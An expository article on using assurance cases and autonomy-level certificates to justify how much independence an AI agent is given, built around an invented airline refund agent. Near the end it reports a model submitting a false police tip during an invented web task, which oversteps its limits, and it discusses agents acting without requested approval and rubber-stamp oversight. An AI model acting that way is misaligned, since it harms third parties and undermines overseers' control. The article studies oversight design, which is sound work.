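# Using assurance cases to justify how much autonomy a software agent is allowed

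## Agents, autonomy levels and the decision to be justified

An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a command that moves money. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide how much it may do before a person checks its work. Nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers face a similar decision about their machines, and many defend it with an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Researchers have begun to ask whether such an argument could also justify an agent's autonomy.

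The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the wording of two leading companies. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, emphasises that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. On OpenAI's wording, software that stops for permission at every step would barely count as an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models, defines an agent more broadly, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. The broader definition is more useful here because it leaves open how closely a person supervises the agent, which is what somebody has to decide.

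In an invented example, an airline builds a service agent that can read bookings and fare rules, change bookings, and pay refunds to a passenger's card. A passenger writes that the airline has cancelled her flight and asks for her money back. The airline can choose how much autonomy to give the agent without changing its model or tools. At one extreme, a clerk handles the case and occasionally consults the agent; at the other, the agent pays the refund with nobody watching.

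### Capability does not settle the level

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. By this definition, a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can have high autonomy if its task is simple and narrow. The airline could require approval for each action by a model that gets every fare rule right, while letting a much cruder one send boarding reminders without approval.

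Usage data give this some support. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the 99.9th percentile of turn length (how long the agent works without interruption) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas capability alone should have produced a jump at each release. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had probably changed how they supervised more than they had given up supervising. Turn length is a loose proxy for autonomy, as Anthropic admits, and all of this comes from one product. Still, at least part of the change came from the users rather than the software. That is also a little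 worrying because familiarity is weak evidence of safety, just as a clerk who has watched several hundred ordinary refunds go through has learned very little about unusual ones.

ExxonMobil's formal procedure, described in *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), gives every agent two grades, one for what it can do (C1 to C5) and one for what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5). The capability grade limits how high the permission grade can be. Within that limit, reviewers look for a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the application goes back for redesign.

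They describe two agents that the company holds one level below the ceiling. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could pursue the goal "find and fix" unaided, but a person supervises it and approves consequential actions, because a careless repair can corrupt downstream data systems. The other helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks itself, but it only advises, because nobody can check its answers against an external ground truth and a wrongly sized piece of equipment can't be corrected once it is down the well. Both decisions depend on how much harm an error would do and who could catch it, and hardly at all on the model's skill. The first decision is less clear-cut than it looks, because Zheng and colleagues call the repair actions reversible but also warn of silent losses of data quality, which nobody would know to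 reverse.

The most important step in their procedure is the question "Is the risk acceptable?" They rely on the company's existing questionnaires to answer it, and do not say what an answer would have to contain.

### Five levels, by the role of the user

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by what is left for the user to do. The right-hand column shows their levels applied to the refund agent.

| Level | User's role | What the user can still do | The refund agent |
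|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plan the whole task, call on the agent for single steps, approve any action it suggests | A clerk works the case and asks for a summary of the fare rules |
| L2 | Collaborator | Edit the agent's work and take over any part of it at any time | Clerk and agent share the case; the clerk corrects the refund calculation directly |
| L3 | Consultant | Give advice and preferences, pause the agent, request changes | The agent runs the case and asks whether to offer another flight first |
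| L4 | Approver | Approve or refuse consequential actions, resolve blockers, set in advance what needs approval | The agent settles everything and waits for a yes before it pays |
| L5 | Observer | Read the activity log and use an emergency off switch | The agent pays |

The boundary between L3 and L4 is the easiest to blur, since the agent stops for a person at both. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a research report. At L3 it asks the user what the report should be like, while at L4 it picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. The L4 user only has to approve the agent's choice, and users approve less carefully over time. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of L4. This is a serious problem because an L4 agent is in practice an L5 agent if the clerk overseeing it approves every refund.

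It is also unclear who counts as the user. Feng and colleagues mean whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, which for the refund agent is the passenger. But *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' needs, points out that the person interacting with an AI system is not always the one who chose its autonomy level or who answers for the consequences. A passenger who confirms her new flight protects herself against a wrong booking, but her approval of her own refund protects nobody. The refund agent's levels therefore have to measure the involvement of the airline's clerk, and the passenger's confirmations count as information for the case.

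*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Chat assistants mostly fell between L1 and L3 and browser agents at L4 or L5. Agents that businesses build for their own workflows often ran at L3 to L5 once deployed, even though people designed them step by step at L1 or L2. ChatGPT Agent alone ranged from L2 to L4, depending on the request. A level therefore describes a way of using an agent, and a claim that "the product is L3" is usually too coarse to check.

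The same index suggests that there was little public justification for these levels. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and only four had a published safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it. They looked only at public material, so some developers may have unreleased evidence.

Many discussions use a simpler three-step scale. A human *in* the loop approves an action before it takes effect, a human *on* the loop watches and can step in, and a human *out of* the loop does neither. ExxonMobil's informal labels for its five levels, from "hands on" through "eyes on" to "mind off", are a finer version of much the same idea. The three-step scale is handy in conversation, but it puts the clerk who plans the whole case at L1 and the clerk who clicks yes at L4 in the same category, "in the loop". This makes it hard to interpret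 Anthropic's estimate that 73% of the tool calls made through its public API had a human in the loop "in some way".

### Agency, and why neither scale is enough

An agent's autonomy level does not specify what the agent can affect. Feng and colleagues use a second term, agency, for the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends heavily on the agent's tools. Their example is an agent that runs all day in the background with only a calculator, which has high autonomy but hardly any agency. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) defines agency as what a system can perceive and affect, and divides it into five levels. These are also numbered L1 to L5, so "agency 5" is a clearer name for the top one.

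| Agency | What the agent can do | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reason over text that someone supplies, and draft from it | Drafts a reply from a booking that the clerk pastes in |
| 2 | Use safe local tools with no access to outside systems | Checks the refund sum in an isolated calculator |
| 3 | Read outside sources without changing them | Looks up the booking and the fare rules |
| 4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts and pending records | Enters a pending change of flight |
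| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo, such as final submissions and payments | Pays the refund |

Whether an action is reversible depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A payment that a clerk approved is as hard to recall as one the agent made alone. Placing an action on the scale still takes judgement. In one of their worked examples, Safin and Balta put an email at agency 4 because it went to human recipients who would notice a misdirected item. Anthropic, by contrast, gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Both seem right, because the emails go to different kinds of recipient. A message from the refund agent promising a passenger money probably belongs at agency 5, along with the payment.

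Feng and colleagues treat the two dimensions as separate levers. Safin and Balta accept this but argue that the settings constrain each other. At higher autonomy a person has fewer chances to correct an error, so reliable work requires limiting agency to what the model can handle by itself. More supervision opens the range up again. Two of their configurations show what goes wrong when one looks at a single scale:

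- The "Supertool" has high agency and low autonomy. A human operator triggers every step, and the agent then updates a database record or sends out a formal notification.
- The "Autonomous Monitor" has high autonomy and read-only access. It scans new legislation continuously and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, while a supervisor watches for exceptions.

The Monitor has more autonomy than the Supertool but less agency, so which one looks more dangerous depends on the scale used. Safin and Balta consider both workable under strict compliance rules, because each one's low setting on one scale compensates for its high setting on the other. They consider an agent with high settings on both scales the hardest to deploy. Such an agent might, for instance, carry out a whole procurement process and write to authoritative records with no sign-off on individual actions. A refund agent that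 pays at L5 also has high settings on both scales.

The coupling is plausible but has only been outlined so far. Safin and Balta draw curves of equal "viability" across the two scales and say that these are qualitative and need empirical work. Read-only access is also riskier than the Monitor makes it appear. If a briefing misstates a law, officials may act on the error, and Zheng and colleagues warn that an agent that only advises can still degrade human decisions.

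The agency scale also omits the size of the stakes, so a refund of 40 euros and a transfer of 40 million are both agency 5. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) comes closer to covering this. It pairs autonomy with "efficacy", which combines how much an agent can change with how consequential its environment is, so the same model scores differently in different environments. It also gives observation-only agents a zero in every environment, which seems too low for the reason just given.

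It is uncertain how many agents combine high autonomy with high risk. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic found that such cases were rare but present, and judged 0.8% of the calls irreversible. A Claude model made these classifications and could not see any later checks in customers' systems. The 0.8% rate is low, but a busy agent would quickly make a thousand calls, about eight of them irreversible at that rate.

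### What would justify a level

A safety case is an assurance case whose stated property is acceptable safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) repeats the standard definition of a safety case as an argument, based on a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The developer writes the safety case, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists its four components: objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the case is valid.

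The assurance case comes from the British nuclear industry. In 1957 one of the plutonium-producing piles at Windscale caught fire, and NEI Magazine's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* says the accident led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces the idea of the assurance case to the same fire, and Feakins and colleagues date its formal introduction to 1965. Guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says that a licence holder must still produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and must arrange to review its cases periodically.

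Feng and colleagues have proposed a counterpart for agents, the autonomy case, which would support a certificate from an outside body. Suppose the airline now runs its refund agent at L4, with a clerk approving every payment, and wants to drop the approval for small refunds. Neither the model's capability nor months without a complaint would show that the agent will stay within small refunds, or that its errors there will be tolerable and someone will find them in time. What argument and evidence would justify running an agent at a given level?

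## How a structured assurance argument is built

Notations for assurance arguments give a labelled place to details that prose can leave out, so a reviewer can object to each one. For example, the airline could defend its change by writing that engineers have tested the refund agent thoroughly, that the payment system limits what the agent can spend, and that any losses will be small. A reader could agree with all of that and still not know how large a "small" loss is, which test relates to which risk, or what the writer assumed.

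### Goal Structuring Notation

Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on arguments. Its users now maintain a common definition through the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), and the current version is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). Engineers normally draw GSN as a diagram, but an indented list can hold the same content. Here is a fragment for the refund agent, with invented figures:

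- G1 (goal): With no clerk approving refunds of up to 50 euros, the agent wrongly pays out at most 1,000 euros in any week.
  - C1 (context): The agent handles direct bookings paid by card in euros, and at most 2,000 cases a week.
  - J1 (justification): The finance department set the limit at 1,000 euros because the clerks' own mistakes cost about as much.
  - S1 (strategy): Argument by multiplying the number of cases, the share of cases with a wrong payment, and the largest possible payment.
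    - A1 (assumption): The fare-rule database is correct.
    - G2 (goal): The payment gateway blocks every refund above 50 euros that no clerk has approved.
      - Sn1 (solution): Log of 500 test refunds above 50 euros.
    - G3 (goal, undeveloped): In any week, at most 1 case in 100 leads to a payment that the fare-rule database does not allow.

About 1 in 100 of the 2,000 weekly cases goes wrong. Each error costs 50 euros, for a total of 1,000 euros a week.

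A goal in GSN is a claim, and it must be a single proposition with a subject and a verb so that a reviewer can judge it true or false. Sentences in ordinary prose often combine several claims. For example, "the agent is well tested and its spending is limited" makes at least two. SCSC also lists words that mean almost nothing until the author defines them, such as "appropriate", "normal" and "timely". "Small" would fit on that list, so G1 gives a sum.

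The strategy explains how the sub-goals together support the goal above them. In prose this is often just the word "therefore". Authors sometimes put a claim in the strategy, as in "argument from the reliability of the gateway", which assumes the gateway is reliable. Nobody then has to support that claim, because only goals need support.

Context, assumption and justification are easy to confuse. Context fixes the scope of a claim. C1, for example, means that G1 does not cover group bookings from a travel agency. An assumption is a statement the author deliberately leaves unsupported. Both apply to the whole argument beneath them. A justification only explains why the author chose a goal or strategy, and it applies to that one element. SCSC gives the example of an author who files "System X has no common-mode failures" (failures in which one cause disables several parts at once) as context.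 This is a risky assumption, but labelling it as context makes it look like background.

A solution is a reference to an item of evidence. It is written as a noun phrase because it makes no claim. G3 has no solution yet, and a diagram would show this with a hollow diamond beneath G3. In a prose report, readers might not notice such a gap.

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements, one for support and one for context. The support arrows must not form a loop, because a goal would then count as support for itself. The notation only documents what the author asserts. SCSC states that using GSN does not establish that an argument is true, but expects it to make debate better and quicker among the people who have to agree.

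### Why evidence needs a stated reason

The other common notation is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence as an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the rule that links the two. A CAE claim corresponds to a GSN goal, and a CAE argument roughly to a GSN strategy. The main difference is that GSN lets an author connect a goal directly to a solution, as G2 connects to Sn1 above, while a CAE author has to put an argument between the claim and the evidence. For G2, the author might write that the 500 attempts covered every route by which the agent can reach the gateway, and that the tested gateway has the same settings as the live one. A reviewer can check both statements, and neither appears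 in the GSN fragment.

People writing an assurance case can still leave out the argument that connects a claim to its evidence. Feakins and colleagues point to a published Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) template for AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack is linked directly to evidence, with no argument between them.

SCSC calls the general fault a "leap of faith". In its example, the claim that an industrial press is acceptably safe rests directly on the statement that a safety cage surrounds the motor and drive belts. The reader has to guess that the cage matters because the machinery could otherwise trap an operator's hands. Once the author states that hazard as an intermediate goal, a reviewer can also ask about the press's other hazards.

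A missing reason can also hide that the evidence is worthless. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) discusses a test oracle, a means of judging whether a test's outcome is correct. Its developers validated it extensively against the previous version of a system, but the requirements have changed slightly since then. The validation sounds like strong evidence, but it doesn't show whether the oracle handles the changed requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that, without further evidence, it gives the claim no support.

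Their test is whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One measure of this, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the probability of seeing evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The result is near 1 for evidence that discriminates well, near 0 for evidence that doesn't, and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the airline offers three months without a complaint as evidence that its agent rarely overpays. Passengers who receive too much money seldom complain, so the chance of three quiet months might be 98% with a careful agent and 95% with a careless one, which gives about 0.02. An audit that compares refunds with the fare rules might come back clean 95% of the time for the careful agent and 5% for the careless one, which gives 0.9. These numbers are invented, and Bloomfield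 and Rushby mostly prefer "low", "medium" and "high" to figures. Comparing the two likelihoods is useful even without numbers, because it shows that the three months without complaints are very weak evidence.

A later summary, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), splits the step in two. A "measured claim" states what the evidence is, and a "useful claim" above it states what the evidence means. For example, "The gateway blocked 500 out of 500 test refunds" is a measured claim, and "The gateway blocks every such refund" is the useful claim. Somebody has to justify inferring the second from the first.

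### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed Assurance 2.0 as a stricter way to build such arguments. It keeps the tree of claims but allows only five kinds of step: making a vague claim precise, replacing one claim with another that implies it, dividing a claim into parts, calculating a value from other values (as in S1 of the refund fragment), and bringing in evidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby also want every step to be deductive, meaning that the parent claim must be true if the claims below it are. Most arguments by division don't meet this standard. Showing that the test oracle and test procedure are sound, and that the engineers tested the right software, proves that the testing was sound only if nothing else could have spoiled it. Assurance 2.0 requires the author to state this as a side-claim ("these are the only threats to the testing") and support it like any other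 claim. A side-claim is much like Toulmin's warrant, the statement that justifies the step from grounds to conclusion. If the author can't yet say what is lacking, a side-claim reading "something missing here" can serve as a placeholder, which stays visibly unsupported until somebody deals with it.

It is debatable whether deduction is the right standard. SCSC describes assurance arguments as generally inductive, so true premises make the conclusion only probable. Bloomfield and Rushby do not claim certainty either, since their premises are only "reasonable or plausible". Their rule moves the uncertainty from the argument's steps to its claims. This seems worth doing because reviewers can then see which claims are uncertain, although the side-claim that a list of hazards is complete will often be the hardest in the case to support.

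Writing a good side-claim takes knowledge that a project team may lack, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend keeping general knowledge in separate "theories". A theory of sound testing, for example, would list everything that can spoil a test campaign and explain why. Experts would review it once, and many cases could then use it. Bloomfield and Rushby even write in their summary that "standards bodies should deliver theories not guidelines". A theory of spending limits for agents with payment tools would be as useful to a hotel as to an airline, but it would need a record of how such limits fail, and agents have been in use for only a short time.

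### A defeater that breaks the refund argument

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt some part of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, a 2024 paper, sorts defeaters by target. A rebutting defeater is a reason why a claim might be false, such as a bank record of an 80-euro refund that no clerk approved. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the possibility that the 500 test refunds went to a practice copy of the gateway. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference, meaning that the conclusion may be false even if everything below it is true. Bloomfield and Rushby use only the terms rebutting and undercutting, and count inadequate evidence as undercutting.

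The refund fragment has an undercutting defeater:

- D1 (defeater, against S1): The agent can pay more than once in the same case.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how a team should handle a defeater such as D1. At first D1 is only a doubt attached to the argument. While it stays open, the step it points to and every claim above that step count as unsupported. The team then investigates and records the result as a small case of its own. Suppose the engineers find that the agent sometimes repeats a payment when the gateway is slow to confirm it, and that in one trial it sent a passenger four refunds of 50 euros. This sustains the defeater. G2 and G3 may both be true, since each payment is within the limit and only 1 case in 100 goes wrong. But 20 wrong cases with four payments of 50 euros each cost 4,000 euros,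 so G1 is false.

GSN shows this with a dashed arrow for the challenge and a cross over whatever the challenge defeats. SCSC warns that people easily challenge valid evidence when the fault is in how the author used it. That would be an easy mistake to make here. The airline could repeat the gateway test with 5,000 refunds and get a flawless log, but the fault in the argument would remain.

If a defeater is sustained, the airline has to change the argument and perhaps the system, or, if the flaw is insignificant, openly accept it as a residual risk. A loss of four times the limit is significant, so the airline could program the gateway to accept one unapproved refund per case and send any further ones to a clerk. The assurance case would then gain a side-claim, "each case leads to at most one unapproved payment", with its own test. Bloomfield and colleagues would keep the refuted defeater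 in the file as commentary, because a later reviewer may well have the same doubt.

The repair also relies on ordinary software and requires nothing more of the language model. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend this approach in general in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They think engineers can't currently understand the inside of a machine-learning component well enough to assure it to a high level, so they surround it with simpler guards that can be assured by conventional means. G2 and the new side-claim depend on such a guard, but G3 depends on the model's judgement, which is probably why it would be the last goal anyone managed to support.

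The search for defeaters stops, in principle, when "no credible doubts remain that would change the conclusion". Bloomfield and Rushby call this indefeasibility. It allows for known doubts, as long as somebody has examined and consciously accepted each one. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a 2025 paper that applies the method to AI models, adds that new threats can appear after deployment, so the team also needs a fast way to raise and rank new defeaters.

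The criterion depends heavily on how hard somebody has looked for defeaters. The software that Adelard supplies for Assurance 2.0 treats every argument step as sound until a person attaches a defeater to it, so a case that nobody has challenged can look just like one that has survived a determined challenge. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest one remedy, a countercase, in which a different team argues that the top claim is false. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed. How to measure the resulting confidence is a separate and contested question.

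### Starting from the operating context

The context of the repaired fragment still has a weakness. C1 limits the agent to 2,000 cases a week, but a storm that grounds the fleet could bring in 10,000. G1 would stop applying that week without becoming false, so the airline would have no argument about an agent that was still paying refunds.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (SACE) makes this problem part of the top-level structure. The University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy first issued it in 2022, and the current version is by Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026). SACE's top claim is that an autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two claims support it, that the system is safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains safe outside that context.

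The method has eight stages. In the first, the developer defines the operating context, which consists of what the system may do autonomously, a model of its domain, and the scenarios it will meet. (For software agents, this raises the question of operational design domains.) The developer must also argue that this definition is good enough to rely on. The second stage is to identify hazardous scenarios within the context, and the third is to write a "safe operating concept", a set of requirements and constraints that would deal with them. In the fourth to sixth stages, the developer derives detailed safety requirements, justifies the design against them, and looks for failures that the design itself could introduce. The seventh stage covers operation outside the context. The developer must show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely in both directions, and follows a minimum-risk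 strategy while outside it. The eighth stage is to verify the system.

For the refund agent, stage seven might mean counting cases and returning every approval to the clerks once the count passes 2,000. Writing this down reveals another problem. In the week of the storm, the clerks would suddenly face thousands of approvals while passengers waited. The airline would have to argue that tired clerks with a long queue check refunds properly, or let the queue grow.

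Hawkins and colleagues limit their scope in ways that matter for agents. They take the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, and they cover work before deployment, leaving operational safety management to other guidance. They deal with individual systems and do not explicitly consider the added problems of several autonomous systems working together, which is how some organisations deploy agents. Their examples come from driving, medicine and homes, so applying SACE to a refund desk extends the method, although an agent that decides without direct human control fits their definition of an autonomous system.

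### The model inside the whole system

The airline probably buys its language model from a developer, which may have its own safety case. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) observe in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that work on such cases has focused almost exclusively on large-scale dangers from a model's capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, considered apart from any particular deployment. Even an entirely correct argument of this kind may not cover how the airline's agent handles refunds.

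BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. It is a GSN structure that joins four arguments:

- The ethics argument covers safety alongside other values, such as privacy and fairness, and explains how the people affected can accept the trade-offs.
- The system argument covers the hazards of the whole system, including monitoring and human oversight. It uses the SACE patterns.
- The purpose-specific model argument covers models trained for one task, with particular attention to their training and test data.
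- The general-purpose model argument covers risks and guardrails of a model that its developer made without a final use in mind. Its evidence comes mostly from evaluations, outside audits and red teaming, in which testers attack the model on purpose.

The refund agent needs the first, second and fourth. "Integrated" means that claims in one argument can refine those in another. Habli and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests sepsis treatments in intensive care. It could wrongly recommend a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to a patient whose pressure is already high. Doctors recognise this as a clinical risk, and engineers must translate it into a penalty during the model's training. If the two groups write separate documents, they can easily lose the connection between the risk and the penalty.

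The ethics argument is relevant even at a refund desk. An agent that refuses any claim it finds unclear would rarely overpay, so G1 would be easy to defend. But the agent would also turn away passengers who write poorly in the airline's language, and this would count as a success in a case that covered only the airline's losses. The wider structure also takes more work, because the airline has to write more arguments and consult more people for a decision about 50-euro refunds. Habli and colleagues partly address this by asking for effort in proportion to risk.

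### Claims that hold only under stated constraints

An airline that buys its model must also account for changes the developer makes to it. Lee and colleagues give such updates, which the system owner may not control, as one reason a claim about an AI system should state its conditions. They reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims they found by how each is limited. The examples in the right-hand column apply these types of claim to the refund agent.

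| Type of claim | What it states | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | The system is acceptably safe for a purpose | The agent is acceptably safe for handling refunds |
| Marginal | The system is at least as safe as a comparator | The agent makes wrong payments no more often than the clerks |
| Constrained | The system is safe under stated conditions of use | The agent is safe for direct bookings paid by card in euros |
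| Envelope-constrained | The system is safe within validated limits, and moves to a safe state when it leaves them | The agent is safe up to 2,000 cases a week, and returns approvals to the clerks above that |
| Capability-limited by control | Something outside the model prevents the harmful action | The agent cannot pay above 50 euros without approval, because the gateway blocks it |
| Capability-limited by nature | The model itself cannot or will not do it | The model refuses to send a refund to a card that did not pay for the booking |

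The last two types are easy to mix up because the behaviour can look identical from outside. If a filter blocks the refund to a strange card, the claim is about control, and an engineer can inspect the filter. If the model refuses because of its training, there is no separate part to inspect, so the airline has to rely much more on tests that try to make the model misbehave. A common form of control is to limit an agent to a list of approved tools. It is fairly easy to check that the limit holds, but an approved tool can still do harm, as happened with the repeated refunds.

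Constraints make a claim easier to support but less useful. They also require the airline to provide evidence that something enforces each one. C1 in the original fragment described a limit of 2,000 cases that nothing enforced.

Lee and colleagues also classify arguments and evidence. An argument may rest on layers of safeguards working together, a comparison with a baseline, an estimate of the system's risk, the explanation and removal of the causes of failure, the system's limited capabilities, or conformity with a standard. Evidence may come from tests, comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, formal proof, field data or study of the model's inner mechanisms. The categories overlap on purpose and are probably most useful as a checklist. The refund fragment argues from estimated risk, and its only evidence is a test, so a reviewer might ask why it contains no field data from the months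 when clerks approved every payment.

Lee and colleagues found that the most common form across the 112 studies was a conditional claim with empirical evidence. They also found three recurring weaknesses. First, studies often compared a system with a baseline without establishing that the baseline was acceptable. J1 has this weakness because it derives the limit of 1,000 euros from the clerks' mistakes, and nobody has asked whether those mistakes were tolerable. Second, many studies did not state how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence was. Third, at most 10% of the studies connected claims to monitoring after deployment. An envelope-constrained claim depends on that connection, since the agent can return approvals to the clerks at 2,000 cases only if something is counting the cases.

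## Claiming a level: autonomy cases and certificates

In an autonomy case, a developer claims that an agent, with its present model, tools and environment, acts at a given autonomy level and no higher. Feng and colleagues model it on the safety case, but the developer has to prove only that the agent leaves its user the role described for that level, not that the agent is acceptably safe.

### From submission to certificate

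To get a certificate, a developer gives a third party the autonomy case and a working agent, deployed privately for testing. The third party could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a nonprofit such as the model evaluator METR, or a company. It runs private tests to check whether the agent meets the objectives in the case. If the agent passes, the third party issues a certificate for the level that the case describes. Otherwise it asks the developer for a new version of the agent, the case or both.

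The certificate is a digital document that gives the highest level at which the agent may operate with particular technical specifications (such as the model, prompts and tools) and in a particular environment. The refund agent's certificate might permit L4 with one version of the model, one set of instructions, and the booking and payment tools, inside the airline's customer-service system. The certificate is included in the agent's metadata, so other developers and agents can look it up. Feng and colleagues expect this to help people who combine agents from several makers. For example, a team of L1 agents would wait for instructions, and a team of L5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer it.

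A change to the specifications or the environment can invalidate the certificate. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool that can alter a database, which creates new situations where the agent may need approval. Moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard could also change how it divides work with its user. The developer then has to repeat the procedure, although the third party may speed it up if the change is minor. Feng and colleagues do not define "minor", which could be hard because even a one-line edit to a prompt could change an instruction such as "ask the clerk before paying". The airline also buys its model, so it might have to renew the certificate whenever the supplier issues an update.

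### Staying at a level and being safe at it

The certificate supports the autonomy claim, which is that the agent acts at level L or below. A buyer could easily mistake it for support for the safety claim, which is that running the agent at level L is acceptably safe.

Suppose the refund agent waits for a clerk's approval before every payment. The autonomy claim for L4 is then true. But the agent may miscalculate refunds on tickets that include a partner airline's flight, and the clerk, who sees only the total, may approve them. The airline then loses money even though the agent has never exceeded its level.

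Tuan and Sanyal (2026) report a real failure of this kind in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*. They ran an agent at a Vietnamese bank to screen new customers in shadow mode, which normally means alongside the real process without affecting it. The agent handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a faulty rule dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. An agent in shadow mode has almost no opportunity to exceed its level, so an autonomy case would have revealed nothing wrong.

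A high level doesn't imply high risk either, as with the agent that runs all day with only a calculator. Agents at different levels can also have similar risks. Feng and colleagues give the example of an L5 agent that can earn money by itself and an L4 agent that can do so only if its user approves a step. A company's safety framework might treat the L4 agent as safer because it failed the test of acting alone, even though the user can approve the step with one click.

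Even the autonomy claim can be unclear at L4, where the agent needs approval only for consequential actions and somebody has to decide which those are. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on certification, describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms in general. It reached a page about an unsolved killing and submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police. If a developer had used that list of prohibitions as the list of actions needing approval, the agent could have sent the tip without approval and still been within L4.

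### What assisted evaluation measures

A developer needs to know which level to claim, and a third party needs a way to check the claim. Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which mainly measure whether an agent completes its tasks. Feng and colleagues propose an assisted evaluation instead. The agent works through benchmark tasks with a user standing by, who may be a person or another AI agent and who logs every intervention. The evaluators choose a success threshold, T, and proceed in rounds:

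1. The agent works alone. If it reaches T on all the main tasks, it counts as L5.
2. If it falls short, the user starts doing what an L4 user does, such as approving or refusing actions.
3. If that is not enough, the user adds L3 help, such as advice, and then becomes more involved each round until the agent reaches T.
4. The evaluators read the logs of the successful round and assign the level that best matches what the user did.

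Rating an agent L1 takes five rounds. To save effort, evaluators can start at the level they expect and then increase or reduce the help.

Here are invented results for a refund agent:

| Round | What the clerk does | Cases handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 84% |
| 2 | Approves or refuses payments | 91% |
| 3 | Also answers questions and gives advice | 96% |

This agent is L3 if the success threshold T is 95%, L4 if T is 90%, and L5 if T is 80%. The same agent's level therefore depends partly on how demanding the evaluators are. This is hard to reconcile with Feng and colleagues' definition of autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, because a success threshold makes the level depend on capability too.

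The evaluation measures how little help an agent needs, whereas the certificate concerns how far its developers designed it to act alone. The two can differ dangerously. Suppose the agent in the table never asks for anything and pays whatever it has calculated. It needs L3 help to reach 95%, so the evaluators might label it L3, but in use it would behave as an L5 agent that is wrong in 16% of cases. Feng and colleagues describe the measure as the involvement "requested" by the agent, so they could answer that the user is supposed to help only when asked. But they also describe a user who becomes more involved each round until the agent succeeds, which measures what the agent needs. A certifier should probably worry most about an agent that needs help and doesn't request it.

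A skilled agent under close supervision causes a different problem. Suppose the airline's software blocks every payment until a clerk approves it. If the evaluators keep the block for the first round, the agent will fail at the first payment, however good it is. If they remove the block, they are no longer testing the agent that the certificate would cover.

Assisted evaluation still seems useful for choosing a level. It estimates the highest level at which the agent performs well enough, much as ExxonMobil's capability grade caps the permission grade. This estimate helps show whether a level is too high for the agent's skill, so it supports the safety claim more than the autonomy claim.

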